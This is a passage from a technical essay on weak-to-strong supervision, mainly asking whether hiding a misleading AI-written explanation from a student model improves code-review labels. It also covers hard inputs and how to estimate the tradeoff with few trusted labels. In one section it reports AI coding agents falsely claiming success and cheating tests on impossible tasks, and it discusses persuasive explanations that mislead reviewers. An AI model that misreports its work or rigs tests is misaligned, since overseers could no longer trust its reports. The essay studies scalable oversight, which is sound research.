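The patient study measured medical need independently of the costs its models were trained on. Hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for programs that give extra care, and the scores often predict future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Costs understate the needs of Black patients, who on average receive less care than equally sick white patients. The study trained two models to predict future costs. The fuller model had 150 predictors, including current health, past costs, age, sex and race, while the simpler model had 128, all about current health. The researchers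 then checked how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

The simpler model found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every program size. Among the studies with real labels, this is the clearest case of a restricted model predicting the truth better than a fuller one.

The study has several limitations. Its data are synthetic, made to mimic patient records that the hospitals couldn't publish for privacy reasons. It counts only diagnosed chronic diseases, so its measure of need may share some of the bias in costs. It removed 22 predictors together, so it doesn't show whether past costs or the demographic facts caused the harm. It also reports totals over all patients, which can hide losses among small groups or hard cases. Finally, the supervisor was a payment system, whose errors come from unequal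 access to care and may be more regular than a person's errors of judgment.

### Deleting the words that produced the label

The closest experiment with a language model comes from text classification. In *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) studied labels that come from keywords. A user lists some words for each category, and a rule assigns that category to any text that contains one of them. For instance, a review with the word "happy" gets the label "positive". Across six data sets, between 11% and 32% of these labels were wrong.

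The keywords are the supervisor's evidence, and they are also informative about the truth, since the labels are mostly right. A student that sees them learns the supervisor's rule. Dong and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the keyword labels. It was confident about any text containing a keyword, so its confidence was a poor guide to which labels were correct. They then made a control set with the same texts and the same rates of each kind of mistake, but placed the mistakes at random. BERT's confidence on this set did track the correct labels. The problem with the keyword labels was therefore that their errors could be predicted from the text, not that the error rate was high.

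Next, they deleted from each text the keywords that had produced its label and trained BERT on what was left. Its confidence became a much better guide to which labels were correct, and they used it to pick the more trustworthy half for training a classifier. On a set of newspaper articles with 26 categories, the classifier scored about 40 points higher on one standard accuracy measure and about 20 points higher on another than when labels were picked by the confidence of a student that had seen the keywords.

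They also found that deleting most words at random can work when nobody knows the keywords. A text usually has one or two keywords and many other words that hint at its topic, so heavy deletion tends to remove the keyword and leave some of the hints. For a text with one keyword and 27 informative words, as is typical of the short news items in one data set, their formula gives a best deletion rate of about 88%. At that rate, 85% of texts lose the keyword and keep at least one informative word. Random deletion often worked better than deleting the keywords, and on the short news items it came close to selecting only texts with correct labels.

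Hiding the keywords did little harm because the rest of a news article contains much the same information. Test results may not contain the information in an explanation of a code change. The restricted student in this experiment only chose which labels to trust, and the final classifier trained on the full text, so the results don't show how well a restricted student predicts by itself. A keyword rule is also a much simpler supervisor than a person who reads explanations.

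### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on the judgments of a person or a weaker model while hiding the evidence that misled that supervisor, and then compared its accuracy on the true answers with that of a student that saw all the evidence. Such an experiment may exist under another name, since researchers on label bias, weak supervision and oversight use different terms. The code review suggests how to run one.

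The researchers would need programs whose correctness they can check independently, for example with a large set of tests hidden from both the reviewers and the students. An AI would write changes to the programs and explain them, and reviewers would score the changes using a few visible tests. Four students would then train on the same changes. Two would see the visible tests and the explanations, and the other two would see only the visible tests. In each pair, one student would train on the reviewers' scores and the other on whether the changes were actually correct.

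The table shows the expected accuracy in an earlier case where the tests settle 60% of changes and give no information about the rest, the explanation is right 60% of the time, and the reviewer simply follows the explanation.

| Student | Trained on the reviewer's labels | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full-view | 60% | 84% |
| Restricted | 80% | 80% |

With true answers, hiding the explanation lowers the student's score by 4 points, which is the information loss. The reviewer's mistakes lower the full-view student's score by 24 points and don't affect the restricted student's. Hiding the explanation therefore gains 24 − 0 − 4, or 20 points. With only the left-hand column, a team would see the 20-point gain but couldn't tell whether hiding different evidence would have avoided the 4-point loss. The main experiments by Burns and colleagues fill only the top row. The admissions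 study comes closest to filling all four cells, because its labels at b = 0 have no systematic error.

Real reviewers would produce less tidy numbers, and the experiment would need some controls. Removing explanations also shortens the input, which may make training easier, so a third pair of students should keep the explanations and lose an equal amount of irrelevant text. Another student should see the code and the tests but not the explanation, which is probably what a team would do in practice. A student that can read code might recover much of the explanation's content from it, and might also learn to guess how persuasive the explanation was.

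The researchers should repeat the comparison with different numbers of labels. If the evidence the restricted student sees doesn't predict the reviewer's error, more labels should widen its lead, because the full-view student learns to copy the error more closely while the restricted student averages out more noise. If the restricted student can learn to infer the error from what it sees, its lead should shrink with more labels, and a small experiment would overstate the benefit of hiding evidence.

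The test set doesn't need to be huge. With about 2,000 test changes, a 2-point difference in accuracy is twice its standard error if the two students disagree on 20% of the changes. The researchers would also have to train each student several times, because chance alone can make two runs on the same labels differ by a point or two.

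## Does the tradeoff get worse on hard inputs?

An experiment of this kind would report one average accuracy per student, measured on changes that the researchers can check. But teams need weak-to-strong supervision most for changes that they can't check. Here, a hard input is one where the supervisor is least reliable and no independent check is available. In the code review, a hard change might touch a part of the program that the tests barely cover, or use a technique that the reviewer has never seen.

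### Splitting the break-even rule by difficulty

For squared error, hiding evidence helps when the supervisor error removed exceeds the information loss. If the visible evidence shows which changes are hard, this break-even rule applies separately to the easy and the hard changes, and the overall gain is the weighted average of the gains on each.

Difficulty can affect every part of the tradeoff. If the tests reveal less about a hard change, the explanation supplies a larger share of the information, so hiding it loses more. If the explanation misleads the reviewer more, hiding it removes more error. If the visible evidence predicts more of the reviewer's mistakes, the residual supervisor error also rises, and the restricted student can't avoid it.

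In the linear example, the restricted student's error is b² and the full-view student's is c², so restricting the student's view can either lower or raise its error.

| Inputs | Weight W deserves (b) | Reviewer's mistake (c) | Information loss (b²) | Error removed (c²) | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Hard, reviewer misled a little more | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.49 | −0.32 |
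| Hard, reviewer misled much more | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 2.25 | 1.44 |

The explanation misleads the reviewer more in both hard rows than in the easy one, but a team can't tell from this alone whether hiding it would help on hard changes. The student can also remain unreliable after a large gain. In the bottom row, hiding the explanation removes almost two thirds of the error, but the restricted student's error is still nine times its error on easy changes.

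The loss in the middle row may not show up in an average. If 10% of changes are hard and have the error rates in that row, the average gain is 0.9 × 0.16 − 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.112. The team would see a clear benefit and hide the explanation, which would raise the error on hard changes from 0.49 to 0.81. The average gain stays positive until a third of all changes are hard.

Residual error can reverse the sign in the bottom row, as it did earlier when the tests predicted an explanation's tone but not its content. If the tests' correlation with the tone is 0.9, hiding the explanation increases the error on these changes by 0.38.

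### Code review with nearly useless tests

Suppose the tests are right on only 55% of hard changes, compared with 80% of easy ones. Half of the hard changes are correct, the explanation is still right 60% of the time, and the reviewer still marks a change "correct" whenever its explanation is confident.

The full-view student copies the supervisor and is right 60% of the time. The restricted student can't do better than the tests, so it is right 55% of the time. Hiding the explanation raises accuracy by 20 points on easy changes and lowers it by 5 points on hard ones.

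The reviewer's habit of following the explanation is the best available policy on hard changes, though it is a mistake on easy ones. A hard change that passes the tests is correct 65% of the time if its explanation is confident and 45% if it is hesitant. If the change fails the tests, the figures are 55% and 35%. The best verdict follows the explanation in all four cases, so also looking at the tests could not improve the reviewer's verdicts. Hiding the explanation from the student therefore removes none of her errors and lowers the team's accuracy by 5 points.

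Squared error favours hiding the explanation in the same situation. The full-view student predicts 1 or 0 for changes whose true chances lie between 35% and 65%, so its mean squared distance from those chances is 0.16. The restricted student predicts 0.51 or 0.49, and its distance is only 0.01. A team should therefore hide the explanation if it wants to know which hard changes are too uncertain to approve without a closer look, and show it if it wants an immediate verdict on each one.

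The restricted student also needs far more labels to reach its 55% accuracy on hard changes. Hard changes that pass the tests are labeled "correct" 51% of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05), a margin of only 0.01 over an even split. To be 95% confident that the majority label is right, the team needs about 6,800 labels for each test result, compared with 190 on easy changes. With 190 labels, the majority is right about 61% of the time, and the student's expected accuracy is 51%.

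If 80% of changes are easy and 20% are hard, the restricted student is right on 75% of all changes and the copying student on 60%, so the loss on hard changes doesn't show in overall accuracy. Per 100 changes, hiding the explanation prevents 16 mistakes on easy changes and causes one on a hard change, so hiding is still the better choice unless a mistake on a hard change is more than 16 times as bad as one on an easy change.

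### Labels that are worse than chance

Suppose explanations of hard changes are misleading, so that a confident explanation accompanies correct code only 40% of the time. A student that copies the reviewer would then be right 40% of the time.

The supervisor labels 49% of the hard changes that pass the tests "correct" (0.5 − 0.2 × 0.05). If the restricted student fits hard changes separately from easy ones, it learns to reject changes that pass and approve changes that fail, and it is right 45% of the time. Hiding the explanation raises its accuracy by 5 points but still leaves it below the 50% expected from random guessing.

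Hiding evidence helps because the reviewer's mistakes average out, but averaging can't move the mean label across one half. If the reviewer is wrong more often than right whatever the test results, the mean label is on the wrong side of one half, and more labels make the student more likely to learn the wrong answer. The student's accuracy on hard changes is close to 50% with few labels and falls toward 45% as labels accumulate.

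The student can't detect this problem from the labels. Suppose instead that the reviewer is right 60% of the time, but faulty changes really do pass the tests more often than correct ones, 55% of the time versus 45%. The label "correct" would again appear on 49% of passing changes. The two situations produce identical data but call for opposite verdicts. To tell them apart, the team needs information from outside the labels, such as a few trusted answers on hard changes or a good reason to believe that passing a test never makes a change less likely to be correct.

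A student can also get this information from the easy changes. Suppose it applies one rule to all changes, again with 80% easy and 20% hard. Passing changes are then labeled "correct" 55% of the time overall, so the student approves them. The student is right on 55% of the hard changes, because passing the tests is still weak evidence that the code is correct. The labels on hard changes would reverse this rule only if hard changes made up more than about 86% of the total.

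| Student | Easy changes | Hard, explanations 60% right | Hard, explanations 40% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-view, copies the reviewer | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Restricted, fits hard changes separately | 80% | 55% | 45% |
| Restricted, one rule for all changes | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| Full-view, trained on true answers | 80% | 60% | 60% |

A more capable student is more likely to notice that hard changes look different and to fit them separately. Doing so helps when the reviewer's labels on hard changes are better than chance and hurts when they are worse.

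Supervision is sometimes near chance in practice. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people labelled examples from a task on which pretrained language models far outperform humans. Their labels were 60% accurate on 100 test examples and 53.8% accurate on 48 training examples. If the labels are 60% accurate, a restricted student whose visible evidence is right 55% of the time would need 6,800 labels per test result, the same as in the code review. If they are 53.8% accurate, it would need about 47,000.

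### What happens to explanations as problems get harder

Whether hiding the supervisor's evidence helps on hard inputs depends largely on the explanation. The tradeoff gets worse if the explanation stays informative when other sources of information do not, and improves if the explanation becomes more persuasive but less informative.

#### Evidence that the supervisor relies on for good reason

The argument that the tradeoff gets worse on hard inputs starts from the fact that people rely on an AI's account when they have little else to go on, and the AI may well know more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered first alone and then again after talking with a language model whose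 initial answers were right on exactly three of the four.

The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after the conversation, still below the model's 75%. The probability a typical participant gave the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the within-view slope, the amount by which the truth changes per unit change in the supervisor's score. Take a student that knows nothing about the subject. Before it sees the model's choice, both answers are equally likely. Once it knows the choice, the truth for a given answer is 75% if the model picked it and 25% if it didn't, a difference of 50 points. The participants' probabilities differed by about 62 points, from 81% to 19%. The slope is about 0.8, well above one half, so hiding the model's answer from such a student would hurt. The participants trusted the model too much, but only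 slightly too much. (The 81% comes from averaging log-odds, which probably overstates the average probability. A lower figure would make the slope steeper and hiding even less attractive.)

By the same estimate, if participants trusted the model just as much while its accuracy fell, hiding its answers would reduce the student's squared error once accuracy dropped below about 66%. For verdicts alone, seeing the answers would still be better until the model was right less than half the time.

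#### Evidence that has been shaped to persuade

The argument that the tradeoff improves on hard inputs is that explanations of the work mislead more often there and reviewers are slow to notice. Participants in the same study also moved toward the model's answer when it was wrong, though only about half as far as when it was right. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, an accuracy of 37.5%, which is worse than chance. If the visible evidence identified such questions, even a restricted student would learn the wrong answers to them.

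More time to check didn't correct the bias. In the second study, 106 people answered 48 questions each, reading an answer from GPT-4 and then researching the question online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Participants' final accuracy was 74%, or 73% if the AI also suggested what to look up. Another ten people who did the research without an AI answer scored 73%. That group is too small to settle much, but the AI's answers may mostly have changed which mistakes people made.

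Training could make the problem worse. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. When developers train an AI on human approval, the errors that remain are mostly the ones that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to become harder to spot as training goes on. In the linear example, c would grow and b would shrink, perhaps below zero, and both changes favour hiding the explanation.

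However, the same pressure can also corrupt the evidence that the student keeps. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from 2026 on impossible coding tasks, where GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. False reports make the explanation misleading, while rigged tests make V misleading. If both happen on the same change, a restricted student doesn't see the false report but still approves the faulty code because it passes the rigged tests. These rates are probably lower on tasks that are hard but possible.

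#### Less knowledge in the labels

Reviewers also add their own knowledge to the labels. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues think many participants answered from memory when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and the advantage shrinks as models improve.

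A reviewer's own knowledge is particularly useful to a restricted student because it makes the label depend on the question itself, which the student can see. When the reviewer only repeats the AI's verdict, the labels are related to the visible evidence only as far as that verdict is. This is why the margin on hard changes in the code review is only 0.01. The margin would widen if the reviewer noticed even a few faults herself.

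#### What decides the sign

For squared error, the tradeoff on hard inputs depends on the within-view slope among those inputs alone. That slope depends on how much the hidden evidence reveals about the truth on hard inputs, and on whether the supervisor gives that evidence more than twice the weight it deserves. For verdicts, the comparison is easier if the supervisor simply follows the hidden evidence, because the team then needs to know whether she or the visible evidence is right more often on hard inputs. Before trusting a restricted student's verdicts, the team also needs to know that the supervisor's labels fall on the right side of one half. Establishing any of these facts requires some correct answers on hard inputs, and such answers are scarce by definition.

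A slope estimated on easy inputs is a poor substitute for the slope on hard ones. In the linear example, the slope is 0.375 on easy inputs but 0.56 in the middle row of the table, so a team that used the easy-input estimate there would hide evidence that the student needs. In the bottom row the slope is also 0.375, so the easy-input estimate would be right.

### The mix of cases in the training data

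Whether the supervisor's errors cancel for a restricted student depends on which inputs the team collects. In the earlier example, the reviewer's errors of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel because confident and hesitant explanations are equally common. If the AI writes confident explanations for 80% of hard changes, the reviewer's average error on hard changes is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.12, and a restricted student trained on them learns to score every hard change 0.12 too high. Its squared error doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02. That is still less than the full-view student's 0.04, but the gain from hiding the evidence falls by a third even though the reviewer's habits haven't changed.

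Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyze a version of this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in most examples but not all. For example, photographs of waterbirds usually have water in the background, and a classifier that relies on the background gets the minority photographed on land wrong. In their linear model, the supervisor learns from correct labels on one set of examples and then labels another set for the student. Both sets have some share of minority cases.

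If minority cases make up the same share of the supervisor's and the student's training examples, the student always beats the supervisor given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student's advantage shrinks with the square of the difference, and it may fail to beat the supervisor even with unlimited labels. Suppose minority cases make up 40% of the supervisor's training examples, 10% of the student's, and 50% of the test set. In the simplest case, where the student represents the cue quite differently from the supervisor, the error caused by the cue is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the supervisor and (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09 for the student. The student also averages out other errors, so it can still beat the supervisor if the cue doesn't separate the two groups too sharply.

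In that simplest case, the student is much like a restricted student. It can't use the supervisor's cue, so it learns the supervisor's average mistake over its own training examples. That average is harmless if those examples have the same mix as the data that shaped the supervisor's habits.

Liu and colleagues checked the pattern on four sets of photographs, using pairs of pretrained image models and training only the final layer. With a supervisor trained on balanced data, students did better as the share of minority cases in their own examples rose. With a supervisor trained on the original, heavily skewed data, students always gained when their examples were equally skewed, but gained less as the examples became more balanced. Adding minority cases to help a student do well on them might therefore do harm if the supervisor providing the labels was trained on few such cases.

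They also propose a repair that doesn't require knowing which cases are in the minority. After the usual training, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the labels less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, and raised accuracy on the worst-off group in the bird photographs by a relative 21%. When the supervisor was trained on skewed data and the student's examples were balanced, the repair worked partly by filtering out minority cases, where the supervisor's labels were least reliable.

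These experiments are limited evidence about hard inputs, because a minority case can be easy for a person to judge and the students saw the whole photograph. But mismatched data has caused problems in other settings too. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the data changed between training and use. Their remedy uses several supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each. It beat other methods by over 30% on shifted data, but it would help less with a bias that all the supervisors share, such as a tendency to favor confident explanations. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), a study of how to identify trustworthy labels, confidently wrong labels can destabilize a student's training altogether when the data shifts.

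### Do rules learned on easy inputs carry over?

In the code review with misleading explanations, the restricted student did better on hard changes when it applied the rule it had learned from easy ones. A team could go further and train only on easy inputs, where the supervisor's labels are good, in the hope that the student will also do well on hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

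Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that a small neural network can learn to label inputs on which its supervisor does no better than chance. Their inputs contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both. In a photograph of a dog, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. The supervisor is a linear model that can't use the hard signal, so it is right exactly half the time on inputs with only that signal. Its labels are much better on inputs with both signals, because it can use the easy one. The student learns the hard signal from those inputs and can then use it where the easy signal is missing.

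This requires several times as many inputs with both signals as inputs with only the hard one. In code review, the inputs with both signals would be changes that the reviewer can judge from the explanation and whose visible evidence also contains something the student can learn to recognize. It also helps that the supervisor is exactly at chance on the hardest inputs, so its mistakes there have no consistent direction. The proof doesn't cover a supervisor that is worse than chance. Overtraining is also a danger, since in the simulations with plentiful data, students that trained until they fit every label ended up with about the same error as the supervisor.

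Experiments on large models have produced conflicting results, several of them encouraging. *AdaPRA* (2026) uses an AI supervisor that checks a data-science agent's work against a list of criteria developed using only easy tasks, most of which involved tables. Supervision with these criteria raised scores by 6.5 points on easy tasks and by 6.3 on hard ones, which included images, audio and molecules. The general criteria carried over to the hard tasks, but the supervisor had to add at least one new criterion on 79% of them, compared with 51% of the easy ones. The additions for hard tasks supplied specialist knowledge that the original list lacked, such as the fact that the time left before an earthquake can't be negative.

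*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's judgement of the student's own answers. Students were almost equally accurate whether they trained on mathematics problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts or on problems that it never solved. Training on grade-school problems recovered over 80% of the usual gain. The teachers had generally been trained more than their students to solve such problems, so this doesn't show that a weaker supervisor's labels on hard problems are equally harmless.

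Performance on hard inputs seems to depend on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simple instances of various procedures and tested them on more complex ones. Every method helped on the harder instances except plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning transferred best. Most weak-to-strong experiments, including the main ones by Burns and colleagues, use a form of supervised training on the supervisor's labels.

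Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, also used supervised fine-tuning and found little transfer between difficulty levels. They ranked the questions in six data sets by how thousands of language models had performed on them and divided each set into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between neighbouring levels and weakened as the gap grew, and when the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse than before. The training labels were all correct, so a biased reviewer would probably make the results worse.

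Their ranking also matters for a team that wants to train on easy inputs, because what is hard for a language model turned out to have little relation to what people consider hard. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in one set of mathematics problems, and in another data set answer length had a correlation of −0.28 with difficulty. A change that the reviewer finds easy may therefore be hard for the student. The team would have good labels for that change, but the student might learn little from it that carries over to the changes the reviewer finds hard.

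#### When a cue is more noticeable than the truth

A student that gets no usable labels on hard inputs might also rely on whatever feature stands out. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using grade-school math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They made one of the two solutions, chosen at random, stand out by adding punctuation, changing its tense or stating in the prompt that a character agreed with it. In one method, they trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity for an easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to the solutions. Other methods used no correct labels.

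None of the methods was reliable. Accuracy dropped most for the cues that were most salient to the model. In another test, on political statements, most methods tended to find a statement's political leaning whether the prompt was about that leaning or about factual correctness. Combining easy-to-hard training with the unsupervised methods helped only partly.

A confident explanation could well be a cue of this kind. Canavan and colleagues placed their cues at random, so hiding them from the student would have lost no information about which solution was correct. A natural extension of their experiment would be to remove the cue and measure how much accuracy recovers.

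The researchers in all of these studies could measure transfer because they knew the answers to the hard questions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a team can't do this for problems it can't judge, so it would have to predict whether its training will carry over. They suggest practising on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't. A team could have ordinary reviewers score difficult code, train both students on those scores, and then ask specialists which student was right. The specialists' verdicts would show whether hiding the explanation helps on code that is hard for the reviewers, but not whether it helps on code that is too hard for the specialists.

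## How can the balance be measured when the truth is mostly unknown?

Specialists' verdicts cost far more than the reviewer's scores, so a team will first want to know how much it can learn without them. Under squared error, it can learn everything about the comparison between the two students except one average, but which student is better can depend on that average.

### Why the reviewer's scores can't decide

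Held-out reviewer scores can't show which student is closer to the truth, because with enough training labels the full-view student always predicts them at least as well as the restricted student. The full-view student learns g, the best possible prediction of the reviewer's scores from the tests and the explanation together. The restricted student learns s = E[g | V], so its squared error on those scores is higher by the misfit, E[(g − s)²], which can't be negative. In the simulations in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, the fuller model predicted arrests better whatever the link between neighbourhood and behaviour, even where it predicted crimes worse.

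Take the changes that fail a single test, with the reviewer's average scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The full-view student predicts her scores better by 0.09. With the true rates of 70% and 50% used so far, hiding the explanation still lowers the student's error on the truth by 0.03. If she is right and the true rates are 90% and 30%, hiding it raises the error by 0.09. Her scores are the same in both cases. (With few labels, the restricted student may predict her scores better because it has fewer inputs to fit, but that isn't evidence about the truth either.)

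Li and Cai construct a pair of worlds in which even unlimited unlabelled data cannot show whether hiding evidence helps or hurts. Three fair coin tosses, u, z and v, are each worth +1 or −1. The restricted student sees u and z but not v. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v in both worlds, so the restricted student learns 2u + z in both. The truth is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

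| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Full-view student's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Restricted student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from hiding v | −1 | 3 |
| Within-view slope | 1 | −1 |

The supervisor gives v exactly the right weight in the left-hand world but weights it in the wrong direction in the right-hand one. Without trusted labels, a team sees the same inputs, labels and pair of students in both worlds. Any procedure it follows, including training many more students or choosing at random, must therefore pick the wrong student at least half the time in one of the worlds.

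A restricted student trained on true answers would have an error of only 1 in either world, so the example doesn't depend on an incapable student. Li and Cai also include a second supervisor, whose labels are −2u + z − v, and the two worlds still look identical. Comparing supervisors shows how their errors differ but not what error they share.

### The one missing average

Write Y for the truth about a single change. Expanding the two squared errors and subtracting them gives

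full-view error − restricted error = E[g²] − E[s²] − 2E[Y(g − s)].

The term in Y² cancels. A team can compute E[g²] and E[s²] by running both students on unlabelled changes, so it needs the truth only for the average E[Y(g − s)]. Li and Cai state their version for linear students, but the algebra holds for any two predictors, so g and s can be the outputs of two trained networks, however well each has learned from its labels.

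The formula is equivalent to the one-half rule. When s is exactly the average of g for each set of test results, the observable difference E[g²] − E[s²] equals E[Var(g | V)], and the missing average equals E[Cov(f, g | V)]. Dividing the missing average by the observable difference gives the within-view slope, so hiding helps when the missing average is less than half of the observable difference. In the coin example, the observable difference is 6 − 5 = 1, and the missing average is 1 in one world and −1 in the other.

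To estimate the missing average, the team multiplies Y by g − s for each change with a trusted label and takes the mean. For the changes that fail a single test, the observable difference is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09 and the missing average is 0.03, which gives the same gain of 0.03 as before. The mean is imprecise because each product is 0.3, −0.3 or 0. The team would need about 940 trusted labels for the gain to reach twice its standard error.

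Subtracting a guess from Y before multiplying by g − s, then adding back the average of the guess times g − s, improves the estimate. That average can be computed from unlabelled changes. With the restricted student's prediction as the guess, about 370 trusted labels are enough. A poor guess increases the number of labels needed but doesn't bias the estimate.

#### What the labels cost

For a single comparison, Li and Cai show that the number of trusted labels needed grows with the noise in each label and with the inverse square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The number doesn't grow with the size of the student, because the team is estimating one average rather than training a model. A set of trusted labels too small to train on can therefore still be large enough to choose between students.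 Close comparisons need the most labels, though a wrong choice in them does the least harm.

A team may want to compare several restricted students, such as one that sees no explanation and one that sees the explanation without its tone. Each comparison needs its own average. Li and Cai simulated the similar problem of judging many supervisors at once. When every comparison depended on the same average, about 100 to 110 trusted labels were enough to get all the signs right nine times in ten, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the averages were unrelated, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256. If the evidence hidden from the restricted students overlaps, the number needed would probably fall between these two cases.

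If the team tries many options and picks the student with the largest estimated gain, that estimate is probably too high. Li and Cai simulated 32 comparisons whose true gains were all zero, and ordinary confidence intervals for the winner missed the true gain more often than they should. Checking the winner on a separate set of trusted labels fixed the problem.

All of this assumes that the trusted labels are right on average, whatever the explanation. Suppose the specialists also read the explanations, and the correct rates estimated from their answers are 80% and 40% instead of 70% and 50%. The estimated slope would be two thirds instead of one third, and the team would wrongly show the explanation to the student. A larger set of such labels would make the team more confident in the mistake. Answers from running the code don't have this problem.

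### Checking only the disagreements

If both students give yes-or-no verdicts, the comparison is simpler. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those changes don't affect the difference in accuracy. The team can run both students on unlabelled changes and get trusted labels for a random sample of the changes on which they disagree, where exactly one student is right.

Suppose the two students disagree on 8% of changes, and the restricted student is right on 120 of 200 checked disagreements. It is right on 60% of them and the other student on 40%, so it leads by 20 points on disagreements and by 0.08 × 20, or 1.6 points, over all changes. The lead on disagreements has a standard error of 2√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), about 7 points, so the 95% margin over all changes is about 1.1 points. A team that checked changes at random would have to check about 2,500 to find 200 disagreements.

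The idea of comparing two models only where they disagree goes back at least to a statistical test that McNemar published in 1947. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, calculates how many labels this takes for a related decision, whether to replace a model with an updated version. If the models disagree on a share ρ of inputs and the team cares about differences larger than ε, the number of labels grows with (ρ/ε)². Labelling inputs at random takes about 1/ρ times as many, which is 12.5 times as many when the models disagree on 8% of inputs. In Balachandran's experiments, the median was 327 labels when labelling only disagreements and 2,906 when labelling at random.

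No labels are needed when the disagreement rate is below ε. Two students that disagree on 0.8% of changes can't differ in accuracy by more than 0.8 points. In the experiments, 56% of harmless model updates passed on this basis alone. Updated models usually agree with their predecessors more than a restricted student would agree with a full-view one, so a team comparing students should expect to save fewer labels.

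The team must decide which disagreements to check before it knows anything about the answers. If it checks a change because a customer complained, for example, the sample will contain too many faulty changes and will favour the student that rejects more. An ordinary 95% margin is also no longer guaranteed to hold if the team keeps looking at the results and stops as soon as one student is clearly ahead. Balachandran's intervals are wider but remain valid whenever the team stops.

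With scores instead of verdicts, two students can have different squared errors even where their verdicts match. The team can still reduce checking in a similar way, because a change that both students score the same adds nothing to E[Y(g − s)]. It can check changes with large score differences more often and give each of them less weight to compensate. To choose among many trained models, the team can also use methods that select which examples to label. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) reports that one such method needed 72% to 75% fewer labels than its best competitor to find a nearly optimal model on one data set.

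Checking only the cases where the two students disagree shows which student is better, but not whether either is good. If the AI rigs the tests and both students approve the faulty change, the team will never check it.

### Trusted labels on hard inputs

Suppose that 20 of the 200 checked disagreements are hard and the restricted student is right on 8 of them, or 40%, with a 95% margin of error of 21 points. The team can't tell from this whether the student is worse on hard changes. Balachandran's method tests each kind of input separately and divides the permitted chance of error among the tests, so a team can learn that a student is better overall but worse on one kind.

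Comparing the two students separately on easy and hard changes requires labels for each group, and the hard group needs more. In the earlier code review example, where the tests are right on 80% of easy changes and 55% of hard ones, the students disagree on 44% of the easy changes, and the restricted student is right in 73% of those disagreements. Detecting that lead would take about 20 checks. The students disagree on 49% of the hard changes, and the full-view student is right in only 55% of those disagreements, so detecting its lead would take about 370 checks. Checking only disagreements saves little here, because the students disagree on almost half of the changes.

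A random sample can also miss a rare kind of change. If a kind makes up 1% of changes, 200 random trusted labels have a 13% chance of including none of that kind. Li and Cai prove that more unlabelled data can't make up for such gaps.

#### Carrying an estimate over

A team with too few trusted labels on hard changes may try to use its labeled changes to estimate how often the unlabeled ones are correct. The usual assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random", is that among changes that look the same in the team's records, those with trusted labels are correct as often as those without. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) makes this assumption about labels that exist only for selected cases. The team also needs overlap, meaning every kind of change has some chance of getting a trusted label. If both conditions hold, and hard changes are 20% of all changes but only 4% of those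 with trusted labels, the team can give each labeled hard change a weight of five.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses both assumptions to get a single estimate. When the person who decides which cases get labels has seen evidence that isn't in the records, the paper derives only a range.

Nobody can check the hardest changes, so they violate overlap, and any estimate for them has to assume something about the within-view slope. Assuming the same slope as on easy changes is risky, as the earlier examples showed, but a weaker assumption is sometimes enough. If the slope is one third on the changes the team can check, hiding the explanation on hard changes is still right as long as the slope there is below one half. The team might have reason to believe the slope stays below one half if it knows that explanations become less informative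 on hard changes and that the reviewer trusts them just as much.

### What checkable cases can hide

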